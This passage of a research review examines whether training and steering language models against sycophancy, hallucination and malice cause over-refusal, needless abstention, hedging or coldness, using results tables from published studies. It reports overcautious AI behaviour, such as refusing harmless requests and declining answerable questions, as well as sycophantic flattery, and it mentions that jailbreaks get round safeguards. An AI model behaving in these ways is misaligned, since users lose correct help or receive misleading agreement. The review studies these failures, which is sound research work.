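Only the eight true claims can reveal a contrarian model. Eight correct answers out of eight rule out a model that disputes everything, but not one that disputes true claims some of the time:

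| Share of true claims the model disputes | Chance of passing all eight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 31% | 5% |

The probe therefore doesn't rule out a substantial contrarian tendency. The claims were also simple, and a model may be more willing to dispute a true statement it is less sure of. The grader checked for the correct fact and ignored whether the answer agreed with the user, so an answer that first objected to a true claim and then restated it would have passed.

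This loophole matters because the Skeptic vector changed the wording of answers as well as their content. When a user posed as the philosopher John Locke, unsteered Gemma called it "an honor to converse with such an influential mind". With the Skeptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree". Gemma chose the same option on that question with and without the vector, so the vector had removed the flattery without changing the model's position. The new wording is formal but polite. However, the researchers did not score harshness, and a few sample answers can't show how often the model was rude.

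A role's name is also an unreliable guide to its effect. The researchers reduced sycophancy by adding a vector for the Contrarian role in Gemma, but by subtracting it in Qwen. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, had only weak and inconsistent effects.

### Fine-tuning models to be warm or cold

Fine-tuning tests more directly whether a colder style changes a model's judgement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. Across four sets of factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. When the user stated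 a wrong belief, the gap grew to 11 points.

They then fine-tuned three of the models, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, on a cold version of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above, depending on the model and the type of question. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm ones.

"Cold" here means direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers told GPT-4o to remove empathy, reassurance, encouragement and exclamation marks, according to the rewriting instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They did not tell it to criticise users or talk down to them, so the training data were closer to the plain answer in the café example than to the harsh one.

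The finished models could still have become harsh, and the researchers' measure of warmth would not have shown it clearly. It compares how probable an answer is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after phrases that name a speaker such as a stranger, an enemy, an examiner or a dictator. An answer could score low because it sounds like an examiner's or because it sounds like an enemy's. The article has no separate score for harshness.

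The experiment also can't show whether the cold models became contrarian, because the researchers added only wrong beliefs to the questions.

### Fine-tuning can reduce empathy by itself

A model may also become colder for reasons unrelated to flattery. For *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations from the same source. They fine-tuned three models on the original answers, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject.

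They measured empathy by having GPT-4o score the models' answers to CounselBench, a set of counselling questions. They measured sycophancy by giving the models 900 questions with two possible answers each and counting how often the models chose the non-sycophantic one.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Original answers | Warm rewrites | Tone chosen by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, empathy score | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
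| Llama-3.1-8B, non-sycophantic answers | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, empathy score | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-sycophantic answers | 6.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, empathy score | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, non-sycophantic answers | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

Training on the original answers lowered the empathy score of all three models, although nothing in that training targeted warmth or flattery. Qwen3's score fell the most, by 0.91, and the model also became slightly more sycophantic. So if a model becomes colder after a developer trains it against flattery, the training data may be the cause. To check, the developer would need to train another copy on the same conversations without the measure against flattery.

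The table also suggests that empathy and sycophancy can change separately. Compared with training on the original answers, training on the warm rewrites raised empathy by about a point or more in each model, but changed the share of non-sycophantic answers by less than one percentage point. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because the models were sycophantic more than 90% of the time before any training and had little room to get worse.

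Shi and colleagues also found that training on the original answers reduced accuracy on many tests, and they argue that the root cause is a mismatch between the training data and the tests, not warmth. The cold models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues are evidence against this explanation, since they learned from the same conversations as the warm models and mostly kept their accuracy. Both findings could be right, since the experiments differed. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were much smaller than the open models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold.

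In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues tried to make models firm only where firmness was useful. They built a dataset of 4,803 examples, with firm answers to prompts that invite sycophancy, warm answers to people seeking emotional support, and direct or professional answers elsewhere. Training on it raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, while training on warm answers to all the same prompts left the share at 3.7%. A firm tone in some of the examples therefore reduced sycophancy a little, but Llama remained sycophantic about 90% of the time.

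### The tone of GPT-4o and GPT-5

The best-known public dispute about flattery concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much attention to short-term user feedback.

OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test, and users in a small trial seemed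 to like the model.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit GPT-4o's flattery and then restored the previous version of the model. The episode shows how flattery can get into a model, but restoring an old version involves no new training, so the rollback is not evidence of whether training against flattery makes a model cold or harsh.

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, against sycophancy and released it on August 7, 2025, with *Introducing GPT‑5*. Gizmodo's *The end of bullshit AI* reports that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in OpenAI's tests, and describes the model as more direct and sometimes "even cold". Many users complained, and about a week later OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), promised small touches such as "Good question"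 and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests.

The complaints are weak evidence that training against sycophancy caused the coldness, even though this sequence looks like an over-correction followed by a partial reversal. GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reported that users also objected to shorter answers, slower responses and tighter usage limits. Short answers can seem curt even if the model was not trained against flattery.

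Users were also comparing GPT-5 with a model that many of them had found flattering, and a neutral model can feel cold after a flattering one. In a comparison by Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings of AI models, GPT-4o came across as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". The evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, which suggests that people can miss a flattering model's warmth even when its replacement is polite.

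The warmer version of GPT-5 is a little more informative. OpenAI changed the model's tone and saw no increase in sycophancy, which fits the view that developers can restore some warmth without bringing back flattery. But OpenAI called the changes subtle, and a sycophancy test might not count an unearned "Good question" as flattery.

Later models don't settle the question either, because the tone users encounter depends on instructions and settings as well as training. OpenAI made its next version warmer by default, according to its *GPT‑5.1* announcement. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the system prompt, according to its *Model release notes*. Users could already adjust the model's warmth in their settings. To isolate the effect of training against sycophancy, researchers would need to train two copies of one model identically except for that measure,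 test them under the same system prompt, and score sycophancy and harshness separately.

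## Does work against hallucination make models hedge or decline too much?

Training a model to decline questions it can't answer usually makes it decline some that it could have answered. Researchers have measured this many times in models trained on "I don't know" examples or rewarded for abstaining. Preventative steering against hallucination (making things up) has also made a model give fewer correct answers, but the researchers did not record what it wrote instead. Researchers have paid much less attention to needless hedging.

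A model asked for the capital of Australia could abstain ("I don't know") or hedge ("It may be Canberra, but I can't be certain"). Both are over-corrections if the model knows the answer well. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat the two as degrees of the same behaviour. But the difference matters to users because the hedged answer still gives them the correct city.

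### Known and unknown questions

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question "known" if the original model answers it correctly and "unknown" if it doesn't. They then look at what the model does with each kind after training. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and training against hallucination changes its answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

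| | Correct answer | False answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 known questions | 42 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 unknown questions | 0 | 10 | 30 |

False answers fall from 40 to 13, and 76% of the answers the model still gives are correct, up from 60%. But the model also over-corrects by declining 15 questions, a quarter of those it used to get right.

The number of questions a model declines doesn't show whether it declines too much, because it includes both questions the model could have answered and questions it couldn't. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, but that figure doesn't show how many of those they could have answered.

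A question can also have an answer that a model is unable to find. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, a common benchmark, classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A model that sensibly declines a maths problem beyond its ability therefore looks over-cautious, because the problem has an answer.

Any model that declines more questions will probably lose some correct answers, so a useful comparison is a model that declines at random. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, propose a score that makes this comparison. It simplifies to:

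score = correct rate − (original correct rate / original false rate) × false rate

The trained model in the table scores 42 − 1.5 × 13 = 22.5. If the original model had declined 45 questions at random, it would have kept about 33 correct and 22 false answers and scored 33 − 1.5 × 22 = 0. A negative score means that training did worse than declining questions at random.

### How "I don't know" spreads

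In refusal-aware fine-tuning, researchers first ask the original model each training question. They keep the correct answer in the training data if the model got the question right and replace it with "I don't know" if the model got it wrong. They then fine-tune the model on all the examples. Zhu and colleagues report that the share of correct answers fell after such training from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches.

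They identify two causes. The first is that similar questions can receive opposite labels. Suppose the original model can name the author of one obscure novel but not of another. Fine-tuning then trains it to answer the first question and decline the second, even though the two produce almost the same activations. The researchers found many such pairs whose activations had a cosine similarity above 0.97.

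The second cause is that the labels go out of date during training. Fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge it already has. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on questions it already answered well, its probability of giving the correct answer rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had started below 50%. Questions labeled "I don't know" keep that label, so the model learns to decline questions it is becoming able to answer.

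The mix of training examples may add to the problem. In the researchers' experiments, four out of five examples ended in "I don't know".

CRaFT drops unknown questions on which the model is improving. It also selects known questions that the model answers with high certainty and unknown ones that it answers with low certainty. CRaFT scored better than standard refusal-aware fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, but it kept fewer correct answers in seven of them. Its advantage came mostly from reducing false answers further, although its stated purpose was to reduce over-refusal.

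### GRAIT's two terms

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that chooses and weights training examples by their gradients (*GRAIT*; Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The method builds on the fact that a training step on one example also changes the loss on others. If two examples' gradients point in a similar direction, learning one helps the model learn the other.

Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient when the model learns to answer question *x* with "I don't know". The first term, refusal influence, estimates how much this teaches the model to decline unknown questions in general:

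refusal influence = *g*(*x*) · (mean *g* over unknown questions)

The second term, stable influence, subtracts how much the same step teaches the model to decline known questions:

stable influence = *g*(*x*) · (mean *g* over unknown questions − mean *g* over known questions)

GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest refusal influence, then gives more weight to those with high stable influence. Suppose example A scores 0.30 for unknown questions and 0.25 for known ones, while example B scores 0.28 and 0.18. A has the higher score for unknown questions, but stable influence is the difference between the two scores, which is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. At the researchers' settings, B would receive about 2.7 times as much weight as A.

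The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. R-Tuning is the standard form of refusal-aware fine-tuning. The questions missing from each total are those the models declined to answer.

| Training | MMLU, correct | MMLU, false | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Correct answers only | 69.5% | 30.5% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| R-Tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 56.6% | 28.3% |
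| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 57.8% | 27.7% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 55.3% | 18.3% |

On TriviaQA, GRAIT is clearly better than R-Tuning, with 10 points fewer false answers for 1.3 points fewer correct ones. R-Tuning's score there is slightly negative, so it did no better than declining at random. On MMLU, GRAIT gives 14.7 points fewer false answers than R-Tuning but also 13.5 points fewer correct ones. That trade is worthwhile only if giving a false answer is at least about as bad for the user as withholding a correct one.

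The second row is a control. Training only on correct answers, with no "I don't know" examples, lowered the share of correct answers on TriviaQA by 6.8 points, so more than half of GRAIT's 11.5-point loss on that test may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from abstention.

Adding the term meant to prevent over-refusal raised the share of correct answers by only 0.3 to 1.7 points across two models and four tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the examples that best teach a model to decline questions it can't answer also teach it to decline questions it can. An example's influence on unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its influence on known ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

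### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Reinforcement learning needs no fixed "I don't know" labels. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. A method called TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of:

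*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The expected reward for answering is negative when *p*, the probability of a correct answer, is below 50%, so abstaining then gives a higher reward, as *TIAR* (2026) notes. Even a perfectly trained model would decline a question that it gets right 40% of the time.

A smaller reward for abstaining should lower that threshold. If abstaining earns −0.9, the model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that models answered almost everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as a false answer, and a much smaller share of questions when it earned −0.9. Raising the reward further made little difference.

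The training algorithm may explain the jump. TruthRL uses GRPO, which subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of seven false answers and one abstention, the abstention is 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because the division cancels the size of the difference. The advantage disappears only if the abstention's reward is exactly −1, the same as a false answer's.

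Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that early in training, the model learns about abstaining mostly from groups of responses that contain only false answers and abstentions. They call the result an "abstention trap". In their smallest-batch run, the model soon declined every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically.

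To avoid the trap, KARL makes the reward depend on whether the model found a correct answer in any of its attempts at the question. If it did, abstaining receives −1, as does a false answer. If it didn't, abstaining receives +1. In an initial stage, half the questions use a simpler reward that is given only for correct answers, so that the model explores what it knows before it learns to decline.

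Gao and colleagues trained two models on Natural Questions and tested them on new questions from the same set:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / declined / false | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / declined / false |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% / 56.8% / 18.4% | 9.3% / 87.4% / 3.3% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
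| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |

KARL reduced false answers without lowering the share of correct ones, so reducing hallucination need not cause over-abstention. But the last row suggests that the models could have answered more. When Llama was rewarded only for correct answers, it got 56.3% right, 13.6 points more than with KARL. This loss doesn't show up in a comparison with the original model, because training can also improve the model's ability to answer.

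Over-abstention can be much worse on unfamiliar questions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, Llama originally answered 81.7% of the questions correctly. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, it answered 10.3% correctly and declined 87.8%. It answered 71.9% correctly after TruthRL and 80.0% after KARL.

Other recent methods also tie the reward to the model's knowledge. *REIN* (2026) penalises abstention whenever one of the sampled answers was correct, much as KARL does, so a lucky guess can count as knowledge. *TIAR* instead sets the reward for abstaining at 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's attempted answers that were correct. The threshold stays at 50%, but the gap between the better and the worse choice doubles. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, estimates *p* before this training. It then lowers the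 reward for abstaining if the model declines too often and raises it if too rarely.

An and Xu have a model answer each question ten times and judge each answer separately. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. The first model earns a reward for labelling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise, plus a reward for being correct. After training on fill-in-the-blank facts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 52.4% of science exam questions correctly and with confidence, compared with 14.6% after R-Tuning. The original model had answered 65.3% correctly.

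### False answers that resemble correct recall

All these methods assume that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this holds for only some hallucinations. A model that knows nothing about a person may name a random city as their birthplace. But a model may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong association between the two. The same association helps it answer correctly when asked where he worked as a community organiser.

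To separate the two kinds, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a false answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. In Llama-3-8B, the activations for associated hallucinations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster.

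They then fine-tuned the model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined:

- 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations
- 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations
- 29.5% of those it had answered correctly

The last two rates are nearly equal, so the training gave no protection specific to associated hallucinations. The model became more reluctant to answer in both cases. Training it directly on associated hallucinations didn't help much, since it then declined only 33% of new ones.

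A model can therefore be over-corrected and under-corrected at once, withholding correct answers while still giving false ones. Associated hallucinations are also more common for well-known subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. These hallucinations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

### Steering towards abstention

Adding a vector can also make a model abstain. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) paired questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", to find a direction for missing knowledge. Adding this direction to the middle layers of an already trained Qwen3-4B made the model decline more of the questions about invented things, but also more of those it should have answered. Adding random vectors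 did not have this effect.

The direction overlaps slightly with one for refusing harmful requests (cosine 0.19). Before steering, the model expressed uncertainty about a film role that doesn't exist. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction, it invented an actress for the role.

These results show that steering can make a model abstain too much, but they do not show that steering against hallucination has this effect. That depends partly on the answers used to build the hallucination vector. If the contrasting answers often admit ignorance, steering away from hallucination probably also steers the model toward some abstention.

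### What happened to the missing new facts?

The most relevant test of preventative steering comes from the team that introduced persona vectors, who wanted to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Learning new facts can encourage hallucination. The model's existing knowledge supports a new fact no more than an invented one, so training on new facts may teach it to make unsupported statements in general.

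The team turned each fact into 20 question-and-answer conversations and fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked the model about each fact in different words and measured hallucination with a separate set of 20 questions.

| Model | Hallucination score | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 20 | About 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | Above baseline | 93% |
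| Preventative steering, coefficient 1.25 | About 20 | 79% |
| Inference-time steering, coefficient 2 | About 20 | 37% |

Preventative steering kept far more of the facts for the same reduction in hallucination, but accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points, or about 140 of the 1,000 facts. Those answers could have become abstentions, false statements or vague replies that left out the fact.

The judge model checked only whether each answer matched the true fact, so the experiment can't distinguish "I don't know" from a wrong name. Hedging alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because a hedged but correct answer would probably count as a match. But the steered model could also have hedged many of the 79% of answers it got right.

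Only the abstentions could be over-correction, and only where the model had learned the fact. With inference-time steering, the model had learned most of the facts, because the same weights gave 93% correct answers without the steering vector. The steering somehow blocked answers, probably in part by damaging the model more generally, since accuracy on MMLU also fell substantially.

With preventative steering, the model may never have learned the missing facts, or it may know them and withhold them. MMLU accuracy held up, which makes general damage less likely but does not show which of these happened. Multiple-choice questions about the missing facts could, since a model that withholds a fact may still pick the right option.

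The hallucination score doesn't show whether the model became too cautious either. A return to about 20 means the model made things up about as much as before on average, but it could have become too cautious about recent events and remained too bold elsewhere.

### Measuring needless hedges

Studies of abstention often count hedged answers as abstentions, so their results don't show hedging separately. An and Xu's model always gives an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and they count every "unsure" answer as an abstention. Some of the correct answers that appear lost in their results may therefore still reach the user, marked "unsure".

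Without special training, models seem to hedge too few of their wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. The 11.1% does not measure over-hedging, because a right answer can be a guess that deserves a hedge. To identify a needless hedge, researchers have to compare the wording with the model's confidence.

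*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares hedging with confidence in models fine-tuned to hedge when they are uncertain. Overall, the fine-tuned models' hedges matched their confidence better than the original models' did. But in two versions of the training, the match worsened most on questions where the model was highly confident. The version that places hedges within the answer made answers less decisive than they should have been, and the version that states confidence as a number gave numbers that were too low. This is direct evidence of over-hedging after fine-tuning, though the training targeted the expression of uncertainty, not hallucination.

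Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in activation space controls how uncertain a model sounds, and that this corresponds only moderately to how uncertain it is. By adjusting that direction in already trained models, they reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30%. A false answer that becomes hedged no longer counts as a confident hallucination, even if it is no more accurate.

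Preventative steering along the same direction could also overshoot by making a model sound unsure of facts it knows well. Invented facts usually sound confident, so a hallucination vector may contain a confident tone as well as invention, and a model that learned to offset the vector could lose some of that confidence. Its answers would still match the facts, so the accuracy figures in the new-facts experiment would not have shown the change.

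## Does work against malice make models refuse harmless requests?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. No published study appears to have measured whether preventative steering against malice has the same effect. Results from ordinary safety training can't settle the question, because safety training gives the model refusals to imitate and preventative steering doesn't.

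### Malice has several opposites

Suppose a user asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a school play. The answers below are invented.

| Behaviour | Answer |
|---|---|
| Malicious | "Use a real one and don't tell the cast." |
| Neutral | "Cut the blade from stiff foam, seal it and paint it silver." |
| Too kind | "What a wonderful project! Your cast is so lucky to have you. Foam works well." |
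| Moralising | "Foam works, but ask yourself whether a school play should show violence." |
| Too cautious | "Foam might work, but have a safety professional inspect it first." |
| Refusing | "I can't help with making weapons." |

Every answer except the first would score about zero for malice or receive no score. The Qwen model that Grant and colleagues used already started at zero, so only measures of these other behaviours could show an overshoot.

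A single answer can combine refusal, moralising and kindness. In a transcript from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a prompt asks Gemma 3 27B to play a sadistic character. The model refuses, calls the character's views unethical and recommends empathy and personal growth. This refusal is reasonable, but a malice vector computed with such answers as the contrast would mix all three traits. Refusal is the easiest of the three to count, and researchers have studied it the most.

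### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked for the cause of over-refusal in the activations of three open models. They trained simple classifiers to tell 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary harmless ones, using the activations at each prompt's last token. The classifiers separated the two groups well, but when given 100 harmless prompts of the kind that models often refuse, they labelled most of them as malicious.

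A simple linear model shows why this matters for training. Suppose a model refuses a prompt *x* when the score *w* · *h*(*x*) is high enough, where *h*(*x*) is the prompt's activation and *w* a set of weights. One training step that teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt *m* adds a small multiple of *h*(*m*) to *w*. The score of every other prompt then changes too:

change in score of *x* = *η* · *h*(*m*) · *h*(*x*)

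Here *η* is the size of the step. If all activations have the same length, a harmless prompt whose cosine with *m* is 0.9 moves 90% as far towards refusal as *m* does, and one with a cosine of 0.2 moves 20% as far.

The classifiers were trained only on clear-cut cases, so their mistakes don't prove that the models lack the information to separate the two kinds of prompt. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered about a third of the prompts in a test of especially difficult cases, so it could tell some of them apart.

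### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, an early test, used handwritten prompts. Later tests, including PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject, used language models to produce more prompts. Refusal rates vary greatly between tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 11% of the prompts in PHTest and 65% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench.

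These figures come from small, old models. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related ability in more recent models, using pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to decline or query. A model that always declines scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models tested, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. However, the reasons to decline include missing information and conflicting instructions, so the result doesn't show how often current models refuse harmless requests because they look dangerous.

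### Safer models that refuse more

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the average share of harmless prompts that the model refused across PHTest, hard OR-Bench prompts and FalseReject. RB is an earlier method that changes how a model represents harmful text.

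| Training | Mistral-7B: attacks / over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: attacks / over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% / 13.5% | 13.7% / 40.3% | 18.1% / 15.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 16.9% / 59.7% | 5.2% / 55.9% | 6.3% / 56.8% |
| RB | 4.0% / 81.1% | 5.5% / 76.0% | 7.9% / 64.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.2% / 21.0% | 8.6% / 25.4% | 17.1% / 14.8% |

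Preference training made Qwen refuse more than half of the harmless prompts, up from 15%. This is clear over-correction, and it would not show up in a test with only attacks.

The researchers' own method trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. To protect harmless prompts, it gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble them. Let *s* be the cosine between a harmful example and the average activation on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The example's weight is then proportional to:

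exp(−*s* / *T*)

The number *T* controls how much the weights differ. With *T* = 1, two examples with cosines of 0.9 and 0.4 would receive 38% and 62% of their combined weight. The researchers also insert the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so the model learns to refuse after seeing more evidence of harm than the prompt alone provides.

In a separate experiment, Llama refused 74.7% of the hard OR-Bench prompts after training without the weighting or the inserted text. The weighting alone lowered this to 54.6%, the inserted text alone to 67.8%, and both together to 41.7%.

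Llama became safer and refused fewer harmless prompts than before training, so improving safety doesn't always increase over-refusal. Mistral became much safer but refused somewhat more harmless prompts. Qwen hardly changed on either measure, so its low over-refusal rate may only mean that the training had little effect.

### Refusals among corrective examples

Developers can also add refusals to training data without meaning to. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, such as dangerous medical advice. One defence was to mix in good examples from a general dataset, chosen because a well-behaved model predicted them much better than misaligned models did.

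Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on these refusals made the model give more incoherent answers to general questions. When the researchers removed examples with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning, incoherent answers fell from 17.0% to 13.4% and misaligned answers fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, averaged over four training datasets.

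The refusals therefore weren't needed to prevent the harmful behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues didn't count how often the models refused harmless requests, so the rise in incoherence is only indirect evidence of over-correction.

### Three kinds of specificity

A measure against malice should leave everything else alone. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call this property specificity and divide it into three kinds:

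- **General specificity** means that the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour stays the same. If a developer steers a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, it should still refuse harmful ones.
- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also holds up under changed conditions, for example when someone adds a jailbreak to a harmful request.

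Researchers tested inference-time steering against over-refusal, which pushes models in the opposite direction from safety training. The steered models answered more harmless requests, largely kept their fluency and general knowledge, and still refused most plainly harmful requests. But they became consistently easier to jailbreak, even when the examples used to build the steering vectors included refusals of harmful requests.

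Goyal and Daumé traced this to the model's activations. A jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations closer to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless requests also makes it answer the jailbroken one.

Steering against malice could cause the same kind of failure in reverse. The model might stop answering harmless requests when they contain alarming words. For example, it might still answer "How do I bake bread?" but refuse the question about the prop knife. Checks of fluency and ordinary questions would miss this.

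### One direction that affects both refusal and sycophancy

Steering against one trait can also change how often a model shows another. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, studied two dimensions that psychologists use to describe emotions: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts, had the model rate each emotion on both dimensions, and then found the two directions in activation space that best matched the ratings.

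Steering the already trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the arousal direction changed both refusal and sycophancy. The first three rows below show how often the model refused, and the last three show how often it chose the user's stated opinion.

| Test | Steering strength | Arousal lowered | No steering | Arousal raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 0.45 | 86% | 8% | – |
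| OKTest (harmless requests) | 0.45 | 86% | 20% | – |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.30 | 93.5% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| Political opinions | 0.30 | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Opinions on language research | 0.30 | 84% | 97% | – |
| Philosophical opinions | 0.30 (0.25 when raised) | 65% | 69% | 71% |

A calmer model therefore refused more and agreed less. Random directions had almost no effect on either behaviour. The very high refusal rates should be treated with some caution, because at a strength of 0.45, 29% to 71% of answers under arousal steering were broken text. At strengths up to 0.20, broken text was rare but the effects were smaller. At 0.10, lowering arousal raised refusals on HarmBench by only 3.5 points.

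The effect on refusal also appeared in Qwen3-14B, where steering did not degrade the text. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench was 89.5% without steering and ranged from 67.0% with arousal raised to 95.5% with arousal lowered.

Sun and colleagues suggest that steering works partly by changing the probability of certain words. About 77% of Llama's refusals opened with "I can't", a phrase that never occurred when it complied. When the researchers stopped the model from adjusting the probabilities of 21 such marker words as it wrote, refusals on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same with random words changed nothing. This mechanism explains refusal better than it explains sycophancy, because the researchers measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, where opening phrases matter less.

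These results suggest that steering against sycophancy could cause over-refusal if the sycophancy vector contains some arousal. Steering against over-refusal could likewise increase sycophancy. The sycophancy score might even hide the problem, since a model that declines to choose an opinion doesn't match the user's.

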